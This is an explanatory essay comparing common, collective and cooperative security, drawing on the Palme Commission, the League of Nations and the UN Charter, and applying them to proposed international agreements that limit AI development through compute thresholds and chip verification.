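# Common, collective and cooperative security, and which of them proposals for AI restraint rely on

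## Three ways for states to be secure together

Common security, collective security and cooperative security are accounts of how states that distrust one another can still be safe. All three took shape in the twentieth century out of fear of war, and people now draw on them in plans to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

Suppose two rival powers are developing a technology that could do catastrophic harm to them and to several smaller states, each partly for fear that the other will get there first. On the common security view, the rivals have to hold back together, because neither can make itself safe while the other feels in danger. Under collective security, all the states would ban the dangerous activity and promise to act jointly against any state that broke the ban. Under cooperative security, they would agree on limits to the technology, report what they have,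 admit inspectors, and rely on that openness more than on threats to keep everyone within the limits.

### States without a government above them

No government stands above states to enforce their treaties, as courts and officials enforce contracts between people. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) showed how the lack of such an authority can alone keep states from an outcome they all want.

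He used a story from Rousseau in which a group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others go hungry. With weapons in place of the rabbit, each state ranks the outcomes from best to worst like this: everyone disarms; it stays armed while the others disarm; everyone arms; it disarms while the others arm. All the states have the same first choice, but a state will still arm if it doubts that the others will disarm, because the worst outcome is to be the only one without weapons. Once it voices that doubt, the others have reason to doubt it too. Restraint is harder in a related game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player would most like to be the only one armed. If they play once, the only rational choice is to arm. Restraint becomes reasonable only when the players expect to meet repeatedly.

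In a *security dilemma*, the measures one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm, even if neither intends harm. Britain wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade and colonies. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It discusses what would follow if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but never mentions the possibility that neither would.

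In Jervis's analysis, the security dilemma depends most on how much harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait and see, but one that a single surprise could ruin has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Before the United States built the hydrogen bomb, Americans argued over how dangerous a Soviet lead would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to withstand one, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the weapon first.

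Governments have traditionally relied on threats and allies for security. *Deterrence* means preventing an act by threatening a loss that outweighs the gain. If a government hopes to gain G from an attack, and thinks there is a probability p that the victim will carry out a threat that would inflict a loss of C, the threat restrains it only when p × C is larger than G. A devastating threat may therefore deter less than a modest but more credible one. Nuclear powers that cannot protect themselves against each other's weapons deter each other, which is called mutual deterrence.

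The members of a *collective defence* alliance such as NATO promise to defend each other against attack from outside. A *defensive coalition* is a temporary partnership, often between rivals, to defeat a threat that already exists, as when the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together. Both can be effective, but they can also worsen the security dilemma, because states left outside may arm against the members' combined strength.

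Agreements to limit arms also need *verification*, which means checking that parties do what they agreed to do. The means include declarations, exchanges of data, on-site inspectors and satellites. Verification helps with Jervis's problem because a state that can count on discovering a breach early loses less by having kept its own word, and so can risk going first. But Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, point out that intrusive inspection exposes a country's sensitive facilities to foreign powers, and that arms control as a whole makes a nation's security depend partly on the cooperation of its likely opponents.

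### The three ideas and where they come from

**Common security** is the view that rivals who can destroy each other can be safe only if each also makes the other safe. Its best-known text is the 1982 report of the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, usually called the Palme Commission after its chairman, the Swedish politician Olof Palme. The commission's members came from both Cold War alliances and from neutral and developing countries. *Policies for Common Security* (1985), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), credits the report with bringing the term into public debate and quotes its central claim: "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense." Palme (1982) explained this claim in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, his speech presenting the findings to the United Nations that June. He argued that no quantity of nuclear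 weapons would make a country invulnerable to nuclear attack, so even ideological opponents could "survive only together".

Under **collective security**, all members promise to act together against any member that commits aggression, and they name no enemy beforehand. States built the League of Nations and the United Nations on this idea. Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, adopted in 1919, a member that went to war in breach of its promises committed an act of war against all the others. The first article of the 1945 United Nations Charter calls for "effective collective measures" against threats to the peace. According to the encyclopedia entry *Collective Security*, the idea emerged in 1914 but the phrase only in the 1930s, and writers later stretched the phrase to cover NATO, a collective defence alliance.

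**Cooperative security** consists of agreed limits on the means of attack, which states maintain more through consent, disclosure and inspection than through threats. *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* (Carter, Perry and Steinbruner, 1992), a Brookings Institution essay, set out the idea two years before Perry became US secretary of defense. Steinbruner's entry on *Cooperative Security* in the International Encyclopedia of Political Science traces the phrase back to the last years of the Cold War. Western analysts had begun to suspect that Soviet forces in Eastern Europe were there to defend Soviet territory, though their layout would also have suited an invasion, and the two sides negotiated measures against surprise attack.

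Specialists do not always use these terms in the same way. Larsen and Wirtz's book gives the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe as an example of collective security. Carnegie Quarterly's *Cooperative Engagement* (1994), an account of the larger Brookings study that followed the 1992 essay, gives the same organisation as an example of cooperative security.

### What AI restraint would limit

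*AI restraint* here means an international agreement that limits how fast or how far anyone develops advanced AI, or who may develop it. Its advocates want to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides such agreements into rules, an institution that enforces the rules and settles disputes, and technical means of checking and enforcing compliance. Most of the proposals it examines rely on controlling hardware. Hardware is easier to control than software, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories.

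Developers make an AI model by *training* it, which means running a program that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the data. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating point operations, which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two. FLOP measures the total work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. The difference matters for a treaty because a slow machine can do as much work as a fast one if it runs for longer.

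According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 10^15 operations per second for each chip. (Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.) The paper also gives a figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. That is three hundred times as much computation, and would have taken the same sixteen chips almost six years.

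*AI chips* are processors specialised for AI work. Their speeds vary widely, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is better suited to measuring capacity for training models than for running them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. About 1.5 million H20s count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet an H20 is arguably more powerful than an H100 for running models.

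In AI, the two rivals of the opening example are the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Dror Poleg used Epoch AI's database of notable models to August 2026 in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* and found that the two countries account for nearly all the training compute behind frontier systems. A limit that excluded both countries would therefore have very little effect.

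They are far from equal, though, which complicates any bargain that starts from parity. They also do not control the whole supply chain, so some of the smaller parties have leverage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and that two of the three producers of the memory these chips need, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

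Verification would probably begin with a *compute threshold*, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible and inspectors must therefore account for every chip. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, because satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden sites is the first task to become unmanageable. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept the inspections. The starting inventory is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025, and its middle estimate would make up about a third of all the compute in the country.

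Whether restraint appeals to a government depends on what it believes about superintelligence. If it expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest, it is in something like the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it would gain most by building the technology while others hold back. If it expects that nobody could control such a system, it has nothing to gain by building one alone, and the remaining question, as in the Stag Hunt, is whether the others will hold back too.

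### Why it matters which idea a plan rests on

The three ideas differ in who the members are, what duties they have and how they respond when one of them cheats. Suppose the United States, China and several other countries have agreed to a limit on training compute, and American intelligence then finds a large undeclared data centre in China, or Chinese intelligence finds one in the United States.

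If the agreement rests on common security, this is mainly a matter for the two governments. In *What is Common Security?*, the peace researcher Hanna Newcombe (1990) described it as an idea for opponents who already know who their enemy is. It concerns what they can do "the day before" an attack, without assigning blame. Washington would want to know why the site exists and what would make Beijing feel safe without it. It would also keep talking. Palme rejected the practice of treating arms negotiations as a reward for an adversary's good behaviour. The smaller countries could help, but the core of the bargain would not depend on them.

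Newcombe likens collective security to criminal law. Members do not know in advance who the offender will be, and they have to act even against a friend. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement that relied on collective security, every other party would have to give up trade at least, and possibly use armed force, against one of the two strongest states in the world. The United Nations Security Council would be little help, because under Article 27 of the Charter it cannot order sanctions or force if a permanent member votes against it, and both states are permanent members.

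Under cooperative security, China would have to account for the site to all the other parties. Carnegie Quarterly describes the work of two defence analysts, Antonia and Abram Chayes, for the Brookings study. They allowed for sanctions but did not believe that the threat of military retaliation could secure compliance. They expected states to comply as long as they found the limits consistent with their own security and could see that others were observing them. The Chayeses therefore wanted the terms to be fair to weaker countries, and the scheme could not work with a significant *holdout*, a state that stays outside an agreement and continues the restricted activity.

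A proposal that combines parts of more than one of these ideas can contain parts that conflict. Inspection, for instance, requires each government to hand over a list of its data centres, but a government that expects the recipients to choose targets from the list has good reason to leave some data centres off it.

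## Common security: safety reached with a rival

If a government leaves data centres off a list because it fears an attack on them, its rival becomes more suspicious and so more likely to attack. Advocates of common security start from feedback loops like this one. They ask each government to treat the fear it causes in an opponent as a danger to itself, and to reduce that fear for its own safety.

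### The argument from mutual vulnerability

The Palme Commission made its case about nuclear weapons, where the argument has four steps.

Each side can destroy the other. The commission consulted doctors and experts from East and West, and heard survivors' testimony in Hiroshima. Palme told the United Nations that the commission had concluded unambiguously that nobody could win a nuclear war, because the catastrophe would make the word "victory" meaningless. It also did not believe that the two sides could keep such a war small. For an exchange to stay limited over days or months, leaders would have to remain rational under intense pressure, command systems would have to keep working, and governments, armies and societies would have to hold together amid unprecedented devastation.

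Palme argues that no defence or lead over a rival removes this danger. A state with twice as many warheads as its rival gains little if the rival can still destroy it.

A frightened opponent is therefore dangerous. A rival might attack because it hopes to gain something, or because it believes it is about to be attacked and wants to strike first. New weapons can make the first kind of attack less likely, because the attacker would lose more, while making the second kind more likely. The danger of a pre-emptive attack is greatest in a crisis, when a government that expects to lose its weapons to a surprise strike has a reason to fire them early. Palme singled out the short-range "battlefield" nuclear weapons in Europe as a risk because commanders were likely to use them early in a conflict.

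So each side has a selfish reason to limit whatever frightens the other. Hans Dahlgren, who worked for the commission and later became a Swedish minister, says in the Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* that "we cannot achieve sustainable security with an adversary by threatening his life".

The argument depends on facts that could change. If one side built a shield that worked, or became able to destroy the other's whole arsenal in a single strike, it could make itself safe without the rival's cooperation. The argument also depends on how much a rival's fear matters. A supporter of deterrence can agree that new weapons frighten the other side and still think them worth having. The commission thought the armies in Europe had long passed the point where adding to them helped. According to Palme, the ratio of forces there had hardly changed in twenty years, while the destruction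 they could cause had grown a great deal.

### The commission's six principles

The commission set out its principles near the start of its report, *Common Security: A Programme for Disarmament*, and the Olof Palme International Center reprints them. In the report's order, and slightly reworded, they are:

1. All nations have a legitimate right to security. The opponent has it too.
2. Military force is not a legitimate means of settling disputes between nations.
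3. Nations must show restraint in the way they express their national policies. Palme took this to include giving up policies that seek advantage through armaments.
4. No nation can attain security through military superiority. Palme proposed parity, or rough equality, as the aim instead.
5. Common security requires reductions in armaments and qualitative limits on them. A qualitative limit restricts the kind of weapon a state may develop, whatever the number. A ban on all nuclear tests was one of the commission's examples.
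6. Nations should avoid "linkages" between arms negotiations and political events. A government should not break off arms talks, for instance, to punish its rival for something done elsewhere.

Palme connected the last of these to parity. Only the parties themselves can settle what counts as parity, and only by negotiating, so a government that accepts parity as the aim has committed itself to keep talking.

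Some of the principles go further than the argument from vulnerability. That argument gives two nuclear powers a reason not to fight each other, but no reason to spare a small neighbour, as the rule against military force would require. Parity also goes further, because two states can be vulnerable to each other without being equals, provided that the weaker one can still do ruinous harm. A plan for the United States and China could therefore rest on common security even though China has far less computing power. The weaker side might still refuse a limit that kept it inferior, and the commission proposed parity to address that problem.

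The commission's proposal for central Europe applied the principles to a case where each side feared something different. NATO had brought in nuclear weapons to offset what it saw as its weakness in conventional forces, and it would have felt exposed if it had simply removed them. The commission therefore called for a negotiated agreement on rough parity in conventional forces, which would make nuclear reductions possible. Within that framework, it proposed a zone free of battlefield nuclear weapons, with a limited number of inspections on demand. Both halves of this bargain concern arms, so it is not linkage in the sense of the sixth principle. Palme complained that critics of the zone had overlooked the conventional half.

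He also answered two of their objections. Some said the zone had little military value, and he replied that, if so, there was little risk in agreeing to it. Others pointed out that the armies could quickly bring the weapons back. Palme conceded that they probably could, but thought the zone would still ease the pressure to use nuclear weapons early. This second reply is weaker, because a rush to bring the weapons back during a crisis could set off the panic the commission wanted to prevent.

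### Known rivals and unknown aggressors

Newcombe defined common security by contrast with two other arrangements. One is the ordinary practice of states, which she called "unilateral competitive national military security". Under it, a state consults nobody, tries to win while others lose, and protects only itself, using force or the threat of it. She noted that common security contradicts nearly every word of that phrase except "security".

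The other is collective security, which she compared to criminal law. A court can hold a trial before it punishes anyone, but when one state attacks another there is no time for a trial, so the scheme's members would have to punish the accused before establishing its guilt. What looks like aggression may be a response to unbearable provocation. The punishment also falls on a whole population, most of whom knew almost nothing of what their government was doing.

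Common security avoids these difficulties because the rivals look for what might lead them into war instead of for a culprit. The causes might include particular weapons, unresolved disputes, injustice or an unrealistic picture of the enemy, and the rivals try to deal with them "the day before", since after a nuclear attack it would be too late. Newcombe had in mind both the superpowers and regional pairs such as India and Pakistan or Iran and Iraq. She admitted that the idea might not help in a war among many factions, like the one in Lebanon.

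She judged the two schemes equally cooperative. Under collective security, law-abiding states cooperate totally against the offender once there is a war, whereas under common security the antagonists cooperate with each other, to a limited extent, in peacetime. Collective security is more international, since it includes many states while common security is mainly for pairs, but it is also far more military.

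Newcombe clearly preferred the scheme without blame, but states that have agreed never to ask who is at fault have no agreed response when one of them attacks or deliberately breaks a limit that both accepted. They can only resume talks or rely on their own weapons. The comparison also helps to sort the dangers that AI restraint is meant to address. Washington and Beijing already regard each other as the rival to watch, so common security suits the race between them. It is much less useful against a developer in some third country whom nobody has yet identified.

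### What the idea requires

Rivals can have common security without liking each other or sharing values. By Palme's account, his commissioners looked for common interests rather than trying to establish "who was guilty of what", and they designed proposals that governments could accept without giving up their basic convictions. In *Some Problems With Common Security*, a commentary on Newcombe and two other writers, Olson (1990) agreed with one of them that enemies with incompatible political systems can still support each other's security. The interest they share as neighbours is "not being frightened of one another's weapons".

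Common security does not require trust either. The commission's European zone came with inspections, which two states that trusted each other would have had little use for. Fear of a rival can exist alongside interest in agreements with it, as it did in Soviet opinion in the last years of the Cold War. Andrei Melvil and Aleksandr Nikitin surveyed 120 Soviet specialists in 1988 for a chapter in Smoke and Kortunov's *Mutual Security* (1991). They found that 42% wanted to base their country's security on agreements with the United States, and 43% said that an American threat existed.

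Common security does not call for one-sided disarmament either. Newcombe rejected it except as a limited first step that invites the other side to respond in kind. The argument from vulnerability leads to the same conclusion, because a state that disarmed alone would become afraid, and its fear would then be the danger.

The first requirement of common security is that both sides realise they have a common problem, as Sundström and Lindh summarise the commission's view in *Towards a New Agenda for Peace and Common Security*. If only one government believes that a race will ruin both, the other will take its restraint for weakness, or for a chance to get ahead.

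The rivals must also be able to limit the capabilities that threaten each other without giving up the ones that protect them. This is a central point of Jervis's article on the security dilemma. A state can make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe if defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, but when the same weapon serves both purposes, giving up what frightens a rival also means giving up protection. In the 1980s many supporters of common security favoured "non-provocative defence". Olson describes this as forces able to punish an aggressor severely but unable to attack a neighbour, and uses Sweden and Switzerland as the models.

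The separation is hard to make with AI. The same chips can train a model for medicine or for weapons design, and a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair will also find them for attackers to exploit. A ceiling on computing power does not distinguish between these uses. It may be easier to draw the line between existing systems and much more capable ones that nobody has built. Two governments that do not yet depend on superintelligence for their defence could both forgo it and keep all the protection they have now. This would stop working as soon as either government came to see superintelligence as its future defence.

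### Objections and replies

Critics complained early on that the term was vague. Olson asked what its supporters were offering "substantively". In the articles he discussed, Newcombe considered the whole world, Arnold Simoni proposed regional associations of neighbouring states, and Dietrich Fischer described single nations that had adopted defensive postures on their own. Olson doubted that such separate decisions would amount to common security. Buzan had warned three years earlier, in *Common security, non-provocative defence, and the future of Western Europe* (1987), that writers were using the term for quite different purposes and that it was "in danger of degenerating into an empty phrase".

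Later usage largely supports Buzan. *Promoting Security*, a chapter of the report *Our Global Neighbourhood*, takes common security to mean that security will not last until everyone can share it, on principles of equity, justice and reciprocity. Langille, in *Sustainable Common Security*, associates it with empathy and the golden rule, and combines it with concern for the environment and inequality in what he calls an "umbrella concept". The Olof Palme International Center and its partners drew up six new principles in 2022, beginning with everyone's right to freedom from fear and want. These may all be good aims, but they would exclude few, if any, peaceful proposals.

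Newcombe thought the looseness might be "a blessing in disguise". She argued that governments tend not to carry out rigid, all-or-nothing schemes, but can adopt a loose collection of measures one at a time and get part of the benefit. That is a fair defence of the idea as a programme for negotiators, but it does not help anyone decide whether a given plan counts as common security. Buzan's reply is more useful for that. He kept the central claim, that the security of states is interdependent, and proposed to put it into effect through non-provocative defence combined with minimum deterrence, meaning a nuclear force only large enough to retaliate. On a reading as narrow as his, a plan counts as common security only if it rests on the claim that neither rival can become safe while the other is afraid, and language about shared humanity or shared prosperity is not enough.

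Another objection is that the argument rests on the assumption that states arm out of fear. Some arm because they want territory or want to overturn the existing order, and a rival's restraint helps such states more than it reassures them. According to this objection, common security works only between two *status quo powers*, the specialist term for states that are content with what they have.

Defenders of common security can answer that rivals need to accept nothing beyond mutual survival. They may go on competing for influence and trade, and each may hope that the other's political system will collapse, as long as neither pursues those hopes by means that would destroy both. An offer of mutual limits can also test a rival's intentions. Jervis observed that where offensive and defensive weapons differ, states that want only to keep what they have can recognise one another by the weapons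 they buy. If a government refuses to limit its means of attack even though its defences would remain intact, that is some evidence that it wants more than it has, but not proof, because a peaceful state may want offensive forces to rescue an ally.

The war in Ukraine is a harder test. In January 2022 the leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including Russia, jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The Olof Palme International Center, which was finishing its report at the time, called the invasion "a catastrophic breakdown in common security". The invasion violated the commission's principle against settling disputes by force, but the argument from vulnerability had never covered the case, because Ukraine could not destroy Russia. A government that knows it could not survive a war with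 its rival may still attack a third country that cannot destroy it. Smaller states have reason to keep this in mind when they are asked to support a bargain between two great powers.

Palme directly addressed the case of a state that thinks it can win, but he mostly responded with reproach, calling any doctrine of victorious nuclear war "dangerous and irresponsible". A government that already held such a doctrine would not have given it up because a commission disapproved.

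A better reply is that evidence can change a belief in victory, because it is a belief about facts. This was presumably why the commission spent so much time on the effects of nuclear war. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won, and Dahlgren remembers them using nearly the commission's own words in their later disarmament talks. He was not a neutral witness to the commission's influence, and the leaders could have reached the same view without it. Still, two governments with very large arsenals said publicly that victory was impossible.

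Another possible reply draws on Buzan's minimum deterrence. If a state keeps enough weapons to retaliate, a rival that wrongly believes it can win will suffer heavy damage if it acts on that belief. This is probably the most dependable protection against such a rival, but it is a threat, and the commission wanted common security to replace deterrence through armaments. In Buzan's version of common security, the rivals keep a small deterrent and remove whatever makes it more frightening than necessary. The commission hoped eventually to do without the threat altogether. But it based its argument on each side's ability to destroy the other, and if disarmament ended that ability, the rivals would need some other reason to stay disarmed.

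The belief that one side can win will probably be harder to dislodge with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because superintelligence has not yet caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima, which Palme could cite. A government that hopes to dominate by building superintelligence first believes that a sufficient lead would make it safe, which is what the Palme Commission denied about nuclear arms. Common security gives such a government no reason to hold back until it stops believing that a lead would protect it, for instance because its rival could do it ruinous harm before the lead took effect.

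## Collective security: all members against an aggressor

A government that expects to win has little reason to care whether its rival is frightened. Collective security threatens such a government instead of reassuring it. If it attacks any member, it will have to face all the others. In the formula for deterrence, p × C > G, uniting many states raises C, the loss an aggressor would suffer. For a century the main dispute has been about p, the probability that the members will keep their promises.

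### What members promised

Under Article 10 of the League's Covenant, members promised to respect each other's territory and independence and to preserve them against outside aggression. The article did not specify how they would do this. If aggression occurred, the Council, a smaller body that included the leading powers, would "advise upon the means".

Article 16 was stricter. Members had agreed to take serious disputes to arbitration, to a court or to the Council, and to wait three months after the result before going to war. If a member broke those promises by going to war, the others had to cut off its trade, finance and personal contacts immediately, including those with states outside the League. But the Council could only recommend what troops and ships each member should send.

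Under this procedure, members did not have to define aggression, because a state that skipped the required steps was in breach whatever the merits of its case. But if the Council, excluding the parties to the dispute, could not agree on a report, every member kept the right to take whatever action it considered necessary, so a government willing to wait could follow the procedure and then go to war legally.

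Article 16 also did not specify who would decide whether a breach had occurred, so each government could judge for itself. In 1921 the Assembly, where all members sat, proposed an amendment under which the Council would give an opinion on the question, without counting the votes of the accused state or its victim. The amendment would also have allowed the Council to let particular members delay their sanctions. The U.S. State Department's annotated edition, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, lists the amendment as still awaiting ratification.

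The United Nations Charter gives one body, the Security Council, the power to determine whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Chapter VII, Article 39). The Council can therefore act before a war starts and without naming an aggressor. It may order members to break off trade, communications or diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers such measures inadequate, it may use force (Article 42).

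Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but Article 48 lets the Council decide whether all of them must act or only some. Under Article 43, members were supposed to sign agreements setting out which forces each would hold ready for the Council, but they have never concluded one. The Council can order a state to stop trading with an aggressor, but it depends on members to volunteer troops.

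### The veto

A decision on sanctions or force needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and the consent of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, a permanent member blocks a decision only by voting against it, not by abstaining. Under Article 27, a state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement. No such rule applies to sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto action against itself or a friendly state.

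The League was tougher in this one respect. Its decisions normally required unanimity, but the votes of the parties did not count in disputes under Article 15. In February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan over its seizure of Manchuria, although Japan voted no, the only member to do so. Japan kept Manchuria and gave notice a month later that it was leaving the League.

That episode is also an argument for the veto. A resolution ordering every state to fight the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant a world war, and members would probably have ignored it. The political scientist John Ruggie traced the design to Franklin Roosevelt's idea of "four policemen", great powers that would keep order together. In the resulting hybrid, the great powers can jointly enforce the peace against every state except themselves and those they protect.

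Both organisations also claimed some authority over outsiders. Under Article 17 of the Covenant, the League would invite a non-member involved in a dispute to accept the duties of membership for that dispute. If the non-member refused and attacked a member, Article 16 applied to it. The Charter requires the United Nations to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as peace requires. An agreement on AI restraint would need a similar provision to bind holdouts.

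### Alliances and coalitions are different

People often use "collective security" for any arrangement in which several states fight on the same side. Keith Payne, a former American defence official, uses it for alliances such as NATO in *A Fading Western Alliance System* (Payne, 2026). In *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support* (Walt, 2025), the political scientist Stephen Walt says that the traditional version cannot have died because "it was never alive". He distinguishes it from looser versions that include military alliances and even arms control treaties between rivals.

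In its wider sense, the term is nearly useless for sorting proposals. *The Illusions of Collective Security*, in The National Interest, also sets out the older meaning, in which members guard against one another. A collective defence alliance instead guards against an outsider, and its members usually joined because they had already identified that outsider.

NATO's founding treaty illustrates the difference. Its members regard an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all, and each then takes the action it thinks necessary. They have not promised to go to war against a member that attacks another. The treaty relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of states to defend themselves, alone or together, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

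A defensive coalition involves no standing promise. Its members owe each other nothing once they have defeated the threat. The Soviet-American partnership against Germany, for example, turned into rivalry within a few years. Because a coalition forms only after a threat appears, it cannot deter as collective security is supposed to, although a potential aggressor may well guess that one will form.

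### Conditions for success

Inis Claude, the scholar who did most to work out the theory, wrote that collective security needs "an extraordinarily complex network of requirements". Reading notes by peixian on Claude's *Collective Security as an Approach to Peace* list the main ones. Membership has to be universal, because any state might become the aggressor or the victim. There should be several great powers of about equal strength, so that none can defy the rest. The other requirements are extensive disarmament and economies interdependent enough for sanctions to hurt.

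Charles and Clifford Kupchan, who defended collective security after the Cold War, set a lower standard in *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* (1991). They accepted that powers would be unequal, as long as the fullest coalition could outmatch any single state. They also thought the major powers needed compatible views of an acceptable international order and at least some sense of belonging to a political community.

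Whether the Kupchans' first condition is met depends on which kind of power counts. If only AI computing power counted, no coalition could outmatch the United States, which has most of it. Economic and military power are spread more widely, so a coalition against the United States would have to rely on those.

Members also have to agree on what counts as aggression. The United Nations did not settle on a definition until 1974, and the encyclopedia entry *Collective Security* calls that definition too full of exceptions to be much help. Governments may disagree about the facts, as they still do about who was responsible for the First World War, or about whether a particular invasion was wrong. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1979 was an act of conquest, but it drove out Pol Pot, whose government had murdered a large part of the population.

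Members must also be willing to act against a friend, or for a state they dislike. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95), the political scientist John Mearsheimer found it hard to imagine the United States using force against Britain or Israel, even if the rest of the world called them aggressors. A European system in the 1990s would have had to rely on its two strongest states, Germany and Russia, but because of old hatreds, many of their neighbours would not have wanted either one to police the region.

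Some critics have said that, given these conditions, collective security is possible only where it isn't needed, since states that agree on so much are unlikely to fight. Mearsheimer, also a critic, thought this unfair because the system is meant to deal with the few states that reject its rules, and requires only that the great majority accept them. He guessed that it could cope with at most two aggressive major powers at a time, and even then with difficulty.

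### Why a majority may not be enough

Suppose every state's power could be measured, and an aggressor held 40% of the total. If all the other states keep their promise to oppose it, it faces the remaining 60%. If states with a third of that 60% do not join, it faces only 40%. The two sides are then equal, and the aggressor has no particular reason to expect defeat.

In general, if the aggressor's share is a, and states with a fraction f of everyone else's power abstain, the coalition has (1 − f)(1 − a). It is the stronger side only when

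f < (1 − 2a) / (1 − a).

If an aggressor has 10% of total power, the coalition stays stronger as long as less than eight-ninths of the other members' power is missing. That limit falls to three-quarters against an aggressor with 20% and to a third against one with 40%. At 50%, there is no margin at all. Collective security therefore works despite a great deal of bad faith when the aggressor is weak, but the margin shrinks as the aggressor's share grows. States that change sides do more damage than those that abstain. Against an aggressor with 40%, the sides become equal if a sixth of the others' power moves to the aggressor, compared with a third if those states only abstain.

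The calculation overstates the coalition's strength, since it ignores distance, delay and disputes over command. The coalition also has to be clearly stronger than the aggressor to make war look hopeless. If that takes an advantage of three to two, the coalition in the example has exactly enough strength when every member takes part.

Members have a reason to stay out of the coalition even when they want the aggressor stopped. Suppose the other 60% belongs to ten states with 6% each. If one stays out, the coalition still has 54%. If three stay out, it has 42%, which is just enough. If a fourth stays out, it falls to 36% and is the weaker side. Up to three states can therefore save their money and soldiers while the aggressor still faces a stronger coalition, and every government would like to be one of the three. This is called *free riding*, which means enjoying a benefit that others provide.

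A purely self-interested government will join if q × B is larger than c, where q is the probability that its own contribution decides the outcome, B is what it gains from stopping the aggressor, and c is what it loses by joining. In a large coalition q is usually small, and for a state on another continent B may be small too. The aggressor can do the same calculation before it attacks, and the more free riding it expects, the lower it will estimate p to be.

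Alliances have this problem too. During the First World War, Britain, France and Russia each tried to get its partners to take more of the casualties, even though they all had the same enemy. *Collective Security beyond the Cold War*, a volume edited by George Downs, concludes that collective security and alliances face the same kinds of limits. The limits are less severe for alliances, though. Allies are fewer, so each contribution matters more, and they generally chose one another because each felt threatened.

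Both treaties contain provisions meant to spread the cost of sanctions. League members promised to support one another financially to reduce the losses that sanctions would cause them. Under the Charter, a state that suffers special economic problems because of sanctions on another has the right to consult the Security Council, but this does not entitle it to compensation.

Some scholars think the system can work even if a few states stay out altogether, as long as the members still have overwhelming force. The formula supports this view when the aggressor is small. Mearsheimer objected that a state that saves its strength while others fight may later attempt conquest itself, and that because members know this, they will trust the arrangement less.

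### Abyssinia, Korea and Kuwait

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League, in October 1935. On 7 October, the members of the League's Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, so disagreement about who the aggressor was did not cause the League's failure. Most members imposed sanctions the following month, but Austria, Hungary and Albania, all close to Italy, refused.

Article 16 of the League Covenant required members to cut off all trade with an aggressor, but the sanctions they agreed on against Italy left out oil, which the Italian army could hardly have fought without. Kissinger, in *Diplomacy*, quotes the slogan of the time, "All sanctions short of war", and argues that joint sanctions are always limited to what the least willing member will accept. Britain and France hoped to keep Mussolini as a partner against Hitler. The League had few other great powers to turn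 to, since the United States had never joined and the withdrawals of Japan and Germany took effect in March and October 1935. Italy completed its conquest of Ethiopia in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

Mearsheimer counts six serious tests of the League in the 1930s, and it failed all of them. The other five were Japan's invasions of Manchuria in 1931 and of China in 1937, the war between Bolivia and Paraguay over the Chaco region, the German occupation of the Rhineland, and the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939. The League expelled the Soviet Union over the attack on Finland, but the expulsion did not stop the war. A count like this somewhat understates the success of any system of deterrence, because it leaves out attacks that never happened. But six open challenges in nine years suggest that few governments with plans for conquest were afraid of the League.

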